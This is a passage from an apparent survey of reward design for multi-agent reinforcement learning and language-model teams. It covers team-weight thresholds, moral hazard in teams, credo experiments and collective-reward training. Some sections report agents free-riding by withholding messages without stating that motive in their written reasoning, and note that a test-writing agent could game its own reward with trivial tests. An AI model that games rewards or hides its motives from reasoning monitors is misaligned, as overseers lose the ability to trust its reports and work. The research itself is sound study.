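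Training on the team reward alone eventually caught up with IRAT near the end of the 50 million steps. The result therefore shows that IRAT learns faster, at least when goals are frequent enough for agents to learn from. It is only weak evidence of better teamwork, because players trained with every method learned to dribble into the penalty area and shoot instead of passing. Wang and colleagues compared IRAT with a sudden switch from individual to team rewards, but not with a team weight that rises gradually, as in OpenAI Five. That comparison would have shown whether the second policy does anything that a good schedule can't.

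### Adjusting the direction of learning

Another option is to keep both rewards as they are and change how the agents' policies respond to them. A learning algorithm usually calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy increases the reward most. The gradients for an agent's own reward and the team's reward can point in conflicting directions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, combine the gradients in a method called AgA. They work with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so learning moves downhill. In simplified notation, the adjusted gradient is

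g = g_team + λ(g_own + H g_team).

Here g_team is the gradient of the team's loss, g_own contains the gradient of each agent's own loss, and H, the curvature of the team's loss, describes how g_team changes as the policies change. Without the last term, the formula would be the additive one again, because g_team + λg_own is the gradient for an agent whose loss is the team's plus λ times its own.

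The curvature term, when λ has the right sign, helps agents settle at good outcomes for the team and leave bad ones. Suppose a single number w describes the policies and the team's loss is w², which is lowest at w = 0. At w = 1, the gradient is 2 and the curvature is 2, so the curvature term is 2 × 2 = 4. Both the gradient and the curvature term are positive, so both push w down towards 0. If the loss is instead −w², then w = 0 is the worst point. At w = 1, the gradient is −2, which pushes w away from 0, but the curvature term is (−2) × (−2) = 4, which pushes it back. AgA therefore adjusts the sign of λ, and Li and colleagues prove that, near these points, the right sign draws learning towards stable good points and away from unstable ones. Since λ also multiplies g_own, a negative λ makes that step count against the agents' own rewards.

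Li and colleagues illustrate AgA with two players whose rewards are smooth functions of both players' choices. When each player followed its own gradient, learning stopped at a poor result for the pair. Following the team's gradient led to a high total, but one player's reward rose and fell sharply on the way. AgA also reached a high total, and its path stayed near a ridge of high reward for that player. Choosing the sign of λ at each step made the path about 15% shorter than keeping the sign fixed. The game was hand-picked and has only two adjustable numbers. They also report that AgA outperformed earlier methods in simulated social dilemmas and in a StarCraft II battle with ten agents, where each policy is a neural network and the curvature is much harder to estimate.

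AgA still needs a value for the size of λ. Other researchers have tried to learn the mixing weights during training. Li and colleagues describe D3C, a 2020 method that adjusts how agents share rewards so that they reach a better equilibrium for the group, and a 2023 extension that can serve other group objectives.

### Selecting rewards by the team's results

Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) avoided having a designer choose the rewards in a three-dimensional version of capture the flag, a game in which two teams try to steal each other's flag. They trained a population of agents at once, each with its own internal reward, which was a set of weights on events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent.

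The agents learned at two levels. Within a match, reinforcement learning trained each agent to maximize its internal reward. Across many matches, a slower process compared agents' win rates and gave weaker agents copies of stronger agents' policies and reward weights, with small random changes to the weights. An internal reward therefore spread through the population only if the agents that learned from it won matches. The agents reached human-level play.

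This avoids fixing the balance between individual and team rewards in advance. An agent can value something that looks purely selfish, such as its own tags, as long as valuing it helps its team win. The slower process also doesn't require identifying which event or player decided a match.

Comparing sets of weights by match results takes many matches, because each match provides only one result. If one set wins 55% of matches against another, it takes about 400 matches before its lead over an even split is twice the standard error. The weights also take time to shape an agent's behaviour, so early comparisons mean little.

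MERL, a 2020 method that Wang and colleagues describe, similarly handles individual and team rewards separately. It trains policies on each agent's frequent rewards with ordinary gradient methods, while an evolutionary algorithm selects among whole teams by their team score. Wang and colleagues think MERL needs too much computation and memory to be practical. They also object that skills pass only from the individually trained policies to the teams, whereas in IRAT the team policy also guides the individual one.

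### Combined rewards in language-model teams

Recent language-model teams mostly add each agent's own reward to the team's. Under SHARP, for example, a worker whose report turns a wrong answer into a right one is rewarded twice, through the team's reward and through its individual credit, much as an agent is under a credo. This duplication is fairly harmless because the two rewards usually favor the same behavior. That isn't true of SHARP's reward for valid tool calls, so its scale needs more care.

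*Kimi K2.5* fades out its bonuses for the same reason that OpenAI Five raises its team weight. Both use an easier signal early in training, then shift to the result that matters.

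## When an agent's own reward conflicts with the team's

In the grid with the water tap, watering was worthwhile for an agent only if its team weight was above one half. The threshold depends on how much reward the agent gives up by contributing, how much the contribution adds to the team's total, and how many others share the benefit. These quantities take a simple form in the public-goods game. Each of N agents starts with some points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by c, which is above 1 but below N, and divides the result equally among all N agents, including any that gave nothing.

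### The weight at which giving pays

An agent that gives one point gets c/N of a point back, so its own reward changes by c/N − 1, which is a loss because c is below N. The team's total rises by c − 1 and its mean by (c − 1)/N. With a team weight of τ, the agent's combined reward therefore changes by

(1 − τ)(c/N − 1) + τ(c − 1)/N.

Multiplying this by N and collecting terms gives c − N + τ(N − 1), so giving pays when

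τ > (N − c) ÷ (N − 1).

With five agents and c = 3, the threshold is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. With fifty agents and the same c, it is 47 ÷ 49, or about 0.96, because the giver gets back only 0.06 points for each point given.

A weight of 0.96 makes an agent less selfless than the number suggests, because it applies to the mean of fifty results. The agent's own result still counts just over three times as much as any one teammate's. In very large groups, this ratio at the threshold approaches c. The giver loses one point and the others gain about three between them, so an agent breaks even if it values a teammate's point at a third of its own.

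Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure the same conflict with the additive formula, in which each agent gets its own reward plus α times the team's total. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which some equilibrium also gives the highest possible total. To calculate it, they start from the best outcome and divide what an agent would gain by departing from it by what the team would lose. In the public-goods game, an agent that holds back one point gains 1 − c/N and the team loses c − 1, so the selfishness level is

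(1 − c/N) ÷ (c − 1).

Again with c = 3, α is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2 for five agents and 0.47 for fifty. These values correspond to the team weights of 0.5 and 0.96.

A larger group can make cooperation harder or easier, depending on whether the agents have to divide the benefit. In the public-goods game, they divide a fixed benefit, so each gets less as the group grows. Apt and Schäfer also analyse a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one agent's contribution gives every other agent the full benefit. If contributing takes 1 point from an agent and gives each of the others 2, the selfishness level is 1 for two agents, 0.14 for five and 0.01 for fifty. Sending information can work the same way, because reading a message doesn't use it up.

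In some games, no finite α is enough. Suppose two agents each choose how much of a common resource to use, and each earns its own use multiplied by (1 − total use). The team does best when they use half the resource between them, say a quarter each, for a total reward of 0.25. If A uses 0.01 more, it gains 0.0024 and the team loses 0.0001, a ratio of 24. If A uses 0.001 more, the ratio is 249, and it grows without limit as the extra use shrinks. The selfishness level is therefore infinite, although the practical problem is mild. At a team weight of 0.8, the agents' equilibrium yields 99% of the best possible total, compared with 89% when each counts only its own reward.

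The selfishness level also doesn't measure whether agents will reach the good equilibrium. It is zero for Hi-Lo because both agents choosing High is already an equilibrium, but they could still settle on Low.

### How agents learned to stay silent

The number-listing task in the s³ experiments, in which four agents had to pool their private numbers, is a dilemma much like the public-goods game. Jha and colleagues compared three training methods on it. Shared reward reached 93% success, individual reward reached 13%, and imitation, which trained the model to reproduce everything that successful teams had done, reached 35%. All three methods started from a model whose teams succeeded less than 2% of the time, and all collected the same number of attempts.

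Agents trained by imitation copy a successful team's redundant messages along with its useful ones and learn nothing from failures. Shared-reward training compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem, so it can discourage whatever the failures have in common. The table shows why teams failed at the start of shared-reward training and in the second half of training under each method.

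| Cause of failure (share of failed teams) | Start | Shared reward | Individual reward | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent never sent a message | 53% | 13% | 74% | 38% |
| An agent asked for numbers but never sent its own | 17% | 1.5% | 9% | 15% |
| An agent had every number but submitted a wrong one | 6% | 71% | 6% | 22% |

At the start, the main cause of failure was agents withholding numbers. Under individual reward, this caused a larger share of failures, about three-quarters. Shared reward nearly eliminated it, so most of the remaining failures were copying mistakes.

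Silent agents also did better than their teammates. In the last quarter of training on individual reward, agents that never sent a message submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did. The silent agents' teams succeeded about six percentage points less often. Part of the silent agents' advantage follows directly from the task, because if one agent withholds its number, no other agent can complete the list.

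Broadcasting early may also have hurt the sender by distracting the teammates whose numbers it needed. Early in training, about 40% of agents whose first turn was interrupted by a teammate's message never sent one themselves, compared with about 12% of the others.

A designer who searched the agents' written reasoning for plans to free-ride would have found almost none. Late in training on individual reward, agents that never sent a message still planned to send their number in 47% of their turns and mentioned reward or credit in only 1%. Training made silence more common, but the agents did not write down a reason for it.

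#### The search task

In the maze, any agent could find the exit alone. Jha and colleagues trained the models on scripted demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often groups of four succeeded on new mazes before and after reinforcement learning. In the last row, each agent trained and searched alone, and the group succeeded if any of the four found the exit.

| Group of four | Before reinforcement learning | After |
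|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, with messages | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Shared reward, without messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Agents trained separately | 81.8% | 80.2% |

The first two rows are similar because agents can use a teammate's reports to find the exit for themselves. This gives them a reason to read reports, but less reason to send them. Each episode ended when the first agent got out, and under individual reward only that agent earned anything, so an agent that sent a helpful message could lose the reward to a teammate.

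The demonstrations may explain why the agents kept sending anyway. The scripted explorers in them announced which branch they were taking and reported the ones they had exhausted, and the trained teams kept sending both kinds of message throughout reinforcement learning. In the number-listing task, by contrast, the models started without demonstrations. The maze results therefore show that individual reward didn't destroy the agents' existing habit of sharing, but not that it would have taught them to share.

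Disabling messages lowered success by 19 percentage points, and teams that could communicate had nearly half as much overlap in the rooms they explored. But the teams without messages started from a policy trained on demonstrations that used messages. Agents trained separately on demonstrations of searching alone also had no messages, but did much better than those teams. Communicating teams beat these agents by only about nine points, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

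#### Larger teams and limits

In the number-listing task, shared reward beat individual reward by 81 points with four agents and 85 with six, but by 55 with eight and 18 with twelve. In the maze, communicating teams beat separately trained agents by a statistically significant seven points in groups of six. The lead was less than one point in groups of eight and disappeared in groups of sixteen, where agents searching separately almost always found the exit too.

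These results come from small models and one training run per condition. Jha and colleagues tested each trained model six times on 32 problems, which shows that the 81-point gap wasn't due to chance variation in testing. A second training run could still have produced different behavior. For example, an individually rewarded team might have happened to start broadcasting early.

### Holmstrom's theorem

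In the cases so far, a designer could remove the conflict by raising the team weight. That may be impossible when the reward is money, since a team can't pay out more than it earns. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies this case for workers who dislike effort and can observe what the team produces but not how much effort the others make.

Suppose two agents' output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of a costs the agent a²/2. The team's surplus, which is output minus total cost, is highest when each agent chooses an effort of 1. Output is then 2 and total cost is 1, so the surplus is 1. If the agents split the output equally, each gets only half of what its extra effort adds, so each chooses an effort of 0.5 and the surplus falls to 0.75. With ten agents splitting the output equally, each would choose an effort of 0.1, and the surplus would be 0.95 out of a possible 5.

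Holmstrom proved that no other way of dividing the output solves the problem. Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) give a full version of the proof. In it, each agent i receives a payment sᵢ(x) that depends only on the total output x, and the payments always add up to x. Payments may jump at certain outputs or be negative, so the rule can include bonuses and fines.

Suppose some such rule makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium. At those efforts, the disutility of each agent's last bit of effort equals the output it adds. If any one agent works slightly less, so that output falls by a small amount ε, that agent saves about ε in effort. To deter this, the rule must cut the agent's payment by at least that much.

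The output is x − ε whichever agent worked less, so the rule can't cut only that agent's payment. It must cut every agent's payment by about ε, or nε in total for n agents. But the payments add up to the output, so their total can fall by only ε. Both conditions can't hold when there is more than one agent.

In the two-agent example, an agent that lowers the output from 2 to 1.9 reduces its own effort cost from 0.5 to 0.405, saving 0.095. Deterring both agents would require cutting their payments by at least 0.19 in total, but the amount available to pay them falls by only 0.1.

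#### Ways around the theorem

The team can have efficient incentives if it gives up some of its output. For example, each agent could get 0.9 if the output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If B chooses an effort of 1, A does best to match it, because that costs 0.5 and earns 0.9, while any smaller effort earns nothing. But it is also an equilibrium for both agents to do nothing, since an agent working alone would need an effort of 2, which costs more than the 0.9 it would earn.

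The threat of paying nothing must also be believable. If the output came to 1.9, the agents would rather divide it than lose it, so someone outside the team must be entitled to keep it. Holmstrom assigns this role to a principal, such as a firm's owner, and suggests that having one gives firms an advantage over partnerships whose members divide everything among themselves.

*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that a contract can sometimes deter risk-averse agents from shirking without discarding any output. Its "massacre" contract fines all but one agent when output is low and gives the fines to the remaining agent, so total payments still equal output. Because the agents dislike risk, the possibility of being fined deters them more than the average loss alone would. This would do little for agents trained to maximise expected return, because they respond only to the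 average loss.

Measuring several outputs separately can also help. *Joint Production in Teams* (Battaglini) shows that if each agent chooses only one level of effort, a team of three or more generally needs just two outputs for an efficient rule that discards none of what the team produces, while a team of two needs three. Agents' efforts affect the outputs in different proportions, so the pattern of a shortfall helps identify who caused it.

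### When simulated agents face the same limit

Rewards in a simulation don't have to come out of a budget, so they can add up to more than the team produces. In s³, every agent receives the whole team reward, so four agents get four copies of it. If the two agents in the effort example each received the full output as reward, each would gain one point for every unit of effort and choose the efficient effort of 1. The designer would then give out 4 points in total for an output of 2.

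A simulation can often also avoid the premise that costs are hidden. In the public-goods game, an agent's own reward already subtracts the point it gave up, so the team mean includes that cost. At a team weight of 1, the rewards still add up to the original total, but every agent gains by giving. This is consistent with Holmstrom's theorem because his agents can divide only their output, and each must bear the cost of its own effort.

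The limit applies again when agents work for different owners. Suppose two companies each supply a language-model agent for a joint project with a fixed fee. They can't both receive the whole fee, and each may be unable to check how much computation the other spends. If the fee depends only on the finished work, each company has a reason to make its agent do less than would be best for the two companies together. Training both agents on a shared reward wouldn't remove that reason, because either company could later retrain its agent or give it a smaller token allowance.

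A similar problem can arise within one company if agents compete for scarce computation. Suppose the designers divide next week's computing time among the agents according to this week's team result, and each agent needs that time for its own tasks. Giving one agent a larger share then leaves less for the others, no matter how the simulation counts reward. Recording how much computation each agent uses would help with both problems, because the agents or their owners could share the costs as well as the proceeds.

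### The smallest transfer that removes a dilemma

Agents that can't create extra reward can still promise one another part of what they earn. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much they need to promise. In the simplest version, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The transfers leave the total reward unchanged. The agents make one binding agreement before they start, so they don't have to negotiate a payment for every action.

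In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects gains 1 point, and an agent that cooperates gives its partner 3. If each agent keeps a fraction s of its rewards and transfers the rest to its partner, defecting earns an agent s points and cooperating earns it 3(1 − s), its share of the partner's 3 points. The two are equal at s = 3/4, so if both agents keep less than three-quarters of their rewards, each gets more points by cooperating, whatever the other does.

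That is a stricter test than the selfishness level, which requires only that one good equilibrium exists. In a Stag Hunt, for example, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries alone does badly. Cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is zero. Willis and colleagues still require a transfer, because an agent that expects its partner to defect would defect too. In their example, each agent can keep at most two-thirds of its reward.

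Agents can keep more of their own reward if they direct their transfers to the teammates that can help them. Suppose three agents stand in a circle, and each can either gain 1 point for itself or give 3 points to the next agent. If each agent divides its transfers equally among the others, it can keep at most 3/5 of its reward. If it transfers reward only to the agent that can help it, it can keep 3/4. The difference grows with the size of the circle. In a circle of ten, each agent could keep only 1/4 with equal transfers, but still 3/4 with targeted ones.

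These contracts need a currency that every agent values equally and a way to enforce the agreement. They must cover losses as well as gains. If two companies shared only their joint revenue and each bore its own hidden costs, a transfer contract would only divide the output, so Holmstrom's theorem would apply again.

#### Dilemmas in learned games

These calculations all assume that the agents choose from a known list of actions with known payoffs. According to Du and colleagues, Joel Leibo and colleagues extended social dilemmas in 2017 to agents that learn complex behaviour over space and time. Cooperation in such games is a matter of degree, and there is no payoff table from which to calculate the threshold.

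Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the threshold by training agents. They first train each agent on its own reward, then make the agents share more and more of their rewards as training continues. The estimate is the largest share of its own reward an agent can keep without the group's total being statistically worse than the best result. The test is demanding because the agents start out selfish and have to unlearn behavior that used to earn them reward.

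In the game Commons Harvest, up to seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties, and not at all once it is bare. In all five training runs, groups of two to four agents kept the patches productive even though they shared no rewards. Groups of five to seven stripped the patches, and their total reward collapsed. An agent that picks an apple gets all of its value but bears only part of the loss from slower regrowth. That part shrinks as the group grows, much as a giver's return does in the public-goods game.

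In one of the two games with seven agents, the group's total averaged 208 when each agent kept 46% of its reward, 295 when it kept 33%, and 540 when it kept 29%. At 29%, a point an agent earns itself still counts about two and a half times as much to it as a point another agent earns. The agents therefore reached their best total without sharing rewards fully, which would have meant each agent keeping only a seventh of its own.

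Where the jump occurs is less certain than the three averages suggest. Agents reached the lower shares later in the same training process, so those at 29% had also practised longer than those at 33%. Training separate groups for the same total time, each with a fixed share from when sharing began, would show how much of the improvement came from extra practice.

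## Whether agents should care only about the team

Groups can do well without fully sharing their rewards, as in Commons Harvest. In a few experiments, agents trained partly on their own reward even produced a higher team score than agents trained on the team score alone, although a short argument seems to rule this out.

### The argument for rewarding only the team score

Let G(π) be the average team score that a joint policy π produces, and let π* be a joint policy that maximizes G. Whatever reward the designer chooses, the agents' joint policy can't score higher than G(π*). So if agents rewarded with the team score always find π*, no other reward can do better. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) describes this ideal case, in which members who all pursue the common objective choose the same strategies that a central manager would choose for them, even if each works out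 its own part.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that agents rewarded with the team score find π*. Even agents that always choose a best reply can get stuck at a worse equilibrium, as in the climbing game. Learning agents may also miss an improvement that one of them could make alone, because noise from their teammates hides its effect. In both cases, a reward with a worse optimum might still lead the agents to a better joint policy than the team score would. An experiment in which this happens shows that a particular kind of learner, with a particular amount of experience, fell short of π*, but it doesn't refute the argument about ideal optimisers.

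### The credo experiments

Radke and colleagues tested their credos, the nested weights for self, team and population, in two games. They tried 21 credos, covering every combination of the three weights in steps of 0.2.

In the first game, 25 agents in five teams of five played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners. Helping a partner gave it 5 points and took 1, 2 or 3 from the helper. Agents rewarded only with the population's mean reward learned to help almost everyone. Universal help gives the highest possible total, so no mixture of rewards could have done much better. The game is easy to learn because each agent has only two actions and sees only its partner's team.

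Agents rewarded only with their team's mean reward often helped outsiders, although this lowered their team's reward. Radke and colleagues suggest that helping teammates gave the agents a strong, clear signal in favour of cooperation. If so, the result depends on the agents not fully optimising their reward, and better learners might stop helping outsiders.

The second game, Cleanup, is a larger version of the dilemma with the water tap. Six agents in three teams of two earn a point for each apple they pick. Apples grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. The researchers ran each credo eight times. The table shows the average reward per agent for four of the credos. The third column gives the share of the variation in an agent's combined reward that comes from its own apples, assuming that the agents' rewards are independent and equally variable.

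| Weights for self, team and population | Weight of an agent's own apples | Own share of variation | Average reward | Typical division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 17% | 230 | Four cleaners, two pickers |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 56% | 306 | Two cleaners, four pickers |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 69% | 299 | Two cleaners, four pickers |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 84% | 250 | Fewer than two full-time cleaners |

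Agents with the second and third credos earned 33% and 30% more than agents with full sharing. Agents with three other credos that put most of the weight on the team also earned at least 30% more. Agents that counted only their own apples did worst.

Radke and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents divided the work. Under full sharing, the two pickers collected more than 700 apples each, and the four cleaners received so much reward from those apples that they never learned to pick. With a self weight of 0.2, an apple was worth 0.33 to the agent that picked it and 0.13 to every other agent. This led two more agents to start picking, while the other two still received enough reward to keep cleaning. When agents put most of the weight on their team, two of the three pairs had one cleaner and one picker, and both agents in the third pair picked.

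They suspect that harder credit assignment is the underlying problem. The third column is consistent with this, but a clear signal isn't enough. The last credo has the clearest signal of the four and still did badly, because a cleaner received only 0.3 of each apple that its teammate picked, so some agents left the cleaning to others.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The 33% figure is for the best of 21 credos, and selecting the best result tends to overstate the gain, although several similar team-focused credos also did well, which makes luck alone an unlikely explanation. The descriptions of who cleaned and who picked come from single runs. In one of those runs, four pickers collected 600 apples each, which would give an average of 400 per agent. This is well above the 306 in the table, so other runs with the same credo probably did less well.

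### Why smaller teams can learn better

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, describe two opposing effects of team size. In their example, visiting one place switches on a reward at another. A lone agent gets nothing for the visit itself, so it may never learn to go there. If it shares rewards with teammates, one of them may be collecting the reward at that moment, and the agent is then rewarded for the visit immediately. More teammates make this more likely. But as the team grows, its mean reward depends less on any one agent, until it carries almost no information about what that agent did.

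They trained teams of different sizes in four environments. In a simple world with four places, a lone agent earned 25% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 67%. Agents in larger teams found it harder to tell good actions from bad. In Cleanup, teams of two and four earned the highest rewards. In Neural MMO, a foraging simulation where agents need both food and water, a lone agent earned nothing and teams of two to four did best.

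These rewards are averages per agent, which makes the results for larger teams hard to interpret. The Cleanup map stayed the same size, so six agents shared an orchard that had served four, and the average could fall even if the team picked more apples in total. The agents' behavior is better evidence of a learning problem. In a team of six, three agents became cleaners, and two of them worked on the same stretch of river. The credo experiments are also a fairer test, because they always had six agents.

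The proof that information vanishes applies as team size grows without limit. A team of six still gets some information from its shared reward, so the proof doesn't rule out six agents learning from it with enough data.

### Agents that adjust their own weights

Trying all 21 credos to find a good one takes a lot of computation. In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) gave each agent a second, slower learner that could change the agent's credo weights in steps of 0.2 after every 96 episodes. In Cleanup, all six agents started with full sharing. Over four trials, their average reward reached 320, which was 21% higher than the 264 for agents whose weights stayed at full sharing. Agents with a fixed weight of 1 on their team did better still.

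In one trial, three agents cleaned and three picked until about halfway through training, when a cleaner switched to picking. Agents with fixed full sharing stayed at three and three. In the earlier experiment, full sharing had typically led to four cleaners and a lower average reward of 230. The software and length of training differed, but the results suggest that one of the four cleaners could have raised the total reward if it had stopped cleaning. If so, the earlier arrangement wasn't an equilibrium, and the agents had missed an improvement.

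The slower learner tries to raise the agent's own combined reward, which creates a new conflict. In Radke and Tilbury's formula, an agent's population weight sets both how much of its reward goes into the common pool and how large a share it gets back. Suppose two pickers collect 700 apples each and all six agents share fully, so each gets 233. A picker that moves 0.2 of its weight from the population to itself then gets 314, while a cleaner that does the same gets only 193. Pickers therefore gain by becoming more selfish, and in the trial one picker ended up with a higher self weight than its cleaning teammate. If every picker kept becoming more selfish, cleaners would eventually receive nothing and the original dilemma would return. Four trials are too few to show whether the weights would settle before that.

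### Social value orientation

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether all agents should care about others to the same degree. They used social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how a person weighs their own gains against other people's. Each agent has a target angle between 0° and 90°. The algorithm calculates the actual angle,

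θ = arctan(average reward of the others ÷ own reward),

and trains the agent on

U = own reward − w × |target angle − θ|,

where w sets how much the angle matters. If an agent earns 3 points while the others average 1, its angle is 18°. An agent with a target of 45°, which calls for equal rewards, misses it by 27°. A target of 0° is selfish, and one of 90° calls for all the reward to go to others.

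This differs from a team weight because the agent's own reward always counts in full, and the angle depends on how the reward is divided, regardless of the total. No agent learned from the team score alone, so the experiment doesn't directly test the argument for training agents that way.

Each population had 30 agents, and five chosen at random played together in each episode. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, which resembles Commons Harvest. In 12 uniform populations per game, all agents shared a target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In 80 mixed populations, the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. An equality score of 1 in the table means that every agent earned the same.

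| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Uniform altruists earned the highest total in HarvestPatch, so a designer who cared only about the total would choose them there. But a few agents collected most of the apples while the rest did the work that benefited others, a variant of the lazy agent problem. Each agent kept to its role regardless of its partners, so a random group of five might have too many agents in one role and too few in the other.

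McKee and colleagues conclude that agents in mixed populations learn more general policies because they meet partners with a wider range of behaviour. Their evidence is the median agent's return, which a few high-scoring agents can't raise by themselves. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because the mixed and uniform populations had different average targets and no uniform population was at 75°. A target of 75° allows an agent to earn one point for every 3.7 that the others average, so it can pick some apples, whereas a target of 90° allows none. The 75° populations may therefore have succeeded in Cleanup because their target was less extreme. At 45°, the only average that both kinds of population shared, their totals were similar given how much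 they varied between runs. In HarvestPatch, the more altruistic populations had slightly higher median returns when their targets were more widely spread, but Cleanup showed no clear pattern of this kind. The agents also played only with members of their own population, so their performance with unfamiliar partners is untested.

### Could better training remove the advantage?

If agents fail because they can't see the effects of their own actions, a designer can improve the credit they receive without changing their goals. With a difference reward, a surplus cleaner would learn how little its cleaning added, without coming to value its own apples above anyone else's. Methods such as QMIX, which divide up the team's value, are another option. In the team-size study, Radke and colleagues accept that such methods work well for fully cooperative teams, and limit their own claims to agents that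 learn separately. Separate learning matters when agents have different owners, who may not allow joint training. The credo experiments didn't test whether partial self-interest or better credit works better when both are available.

Larger batches could also help. Under the simple model behind the third column of the credo table, agents with full sharing need about 3.3 times as much data as those with weights of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 to estimate their own effect equally well. Many designers could collect that much. Zarov and colleagues increased their batches by more than that factor, and their organisations learned to divide work using a shared advantage. But extra data helps only while agents still try alternatives. Radke and Tilbury trained for twice as many steps as the original credo experiment, and agents with full sharing still ended up with one cleaner too many.

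A third option is to start with a low team weight and raise it later, as in OpenAI Five. Partial self-interest could help four agents learn to pick and two to clean, after which the designer could switch to full sharing. If that division is the best one, no agent would then gain by leaving it. With mixed reward weights of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, an agent gains by taking one apple for itself even if the others lose two as a result, and full sharing would remove that incentive. The credo experiments used fixed weights, so they don't show whether the good division would survive the switch. If it did, it would be better to start training with a mixed reward and finish with the team score alone.

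### Tests with language-model agents

No published experiment up to late 2026 appears to have repeated the credo or mixed-population findings with language-model agents. Many developers combine shared and individual rewards. Zhang notes that shared rewards are known to lead to free-riding, and that individual rewards can lead agents to overfit to subtasks they can solve alone. But the training studies closest to the question don't compare a range of team weights in their main tests.

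In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents on the team's reward plus a reward for each agent's role, weighting the two rewards equally without tuning. In programming tasks, one agent wrote code and the other wrote tests for it. The team's reward was the share of reference tests that the code passed, and the tester's own reward was the share of its tests that a correct program passed. A tester could earn all of its own reward by writing tests that any program would pass, so the incentive to write useful tests had to come from the team's reward.

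On a path-planning task, Zhao and colleagues' agents reached 96% accuracy after training together. Agents trained separately reached 16% when paired, and swapping the jointly trained agents' roles reduced their accuracy to 6%. This is strong evidence that the jointly trained agents had learned to work with each other in particular roles. It doesn't show whether the role rewards helped, because the researchers didn't vary the weight of those rewards.

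*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gives team success a weight of 0.50, an agent's local correctness 0.35 and its final correctness 0.15. Its primary evaluation uses the same weights for every model and training method. The s³ experiments compared shared with individual reward but didn't report mixtures of the two. Avalon-M1 relies on a collective reward, although Zarov and colleagues also penalise the turns in which an agent makes a faulty tool call. Those penalties discourage errors without giving agents their own goals.

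Other studies use prompts to vary how much language-model agents care about others. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) aims to make models behave more like human players in a social dilemma, rather than to raise a team's score. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) gives the leaders of simulated groups personas that range from competitive to altruistic. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) raises the possibility that models have prosocial habits that such prompts can't fully override.

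*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) is the closest parallel to McKee and colleagues' work on mixed populations. In simulations with simple rule-based agents, altruists did best when a shared resource grew slowly, and populations that were half altruistic and half selfish did best when it grew quickly. The paper's language-model agents got their motives from a prompt, so their results don't show what training on different rewards would do.

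The Cleanup results may not apply to teams of language models that share one set of weights. In Cleanup, each agent learned separately and could settle into cleaning permanently. With shared weights, partial self-interest might still give a team a clearer training signal, but it would be less effective at moving a single agent out of a role the team no longer needs, because every update changes all the copies.

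## How agents trained on a team score behave in other situations

A team score applies only to the tasks the agents are trained on. After training, the agents may meet other groups, rival teams and people outside the team, and the score doesn't determine how the agents will treat them. While an agent learns from a collective reward, it never has to choose between its own gain and its team's, because the two are the same number. The score doesn't include outsiders unless the task does.

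Training might therefore give agents a concern for groups in general, for their own group only, or for neither. (As with "goal", "concern" refers only to behaviour here.) These hypotheses make different predictions.

| Hypothesis | A common pool, with no punishment | Two rival teams | Wrongdoing inside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in general | Agents give generously | They give to a pool that benefits both teams | They refuse to take part and warn outsiders |
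| Own group only | Agents give generously | They give to their own team and may attack the rival | They go along with it, or refuse but tell no outsider |
| Neither | Agents give only when it pays | They mostly keep what they have | It depends on their own stake and on habits from earlier training |

If training on a team score creates one of these concerns, the behaviour in its row should become more common as training goes on.

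### Games about cooperation

Zarov and colleagues looked for such trends in Avalon-M1, the model they had trained to work as an organisation on one collective reward. They tested ten checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), from step 50 to step 200, on games and scenarios they had not explicitly trained the model on.

One was a public-goods game. Without punishment, agents gave the common pool an average of 49% of their endowment at step 50 and 81% at step 100. The average fell to 31% at step 150, then recovered to between 50% and 53% over the last three checkpoints. Agents at every checkpoint gave generously at first, but from step 150 their contributions tended to shrink as the game went on. Nobody gave anything in the final round in 71% of these later runs, compared with 23% at step 100. When the game included a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%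 at every checkpoint.

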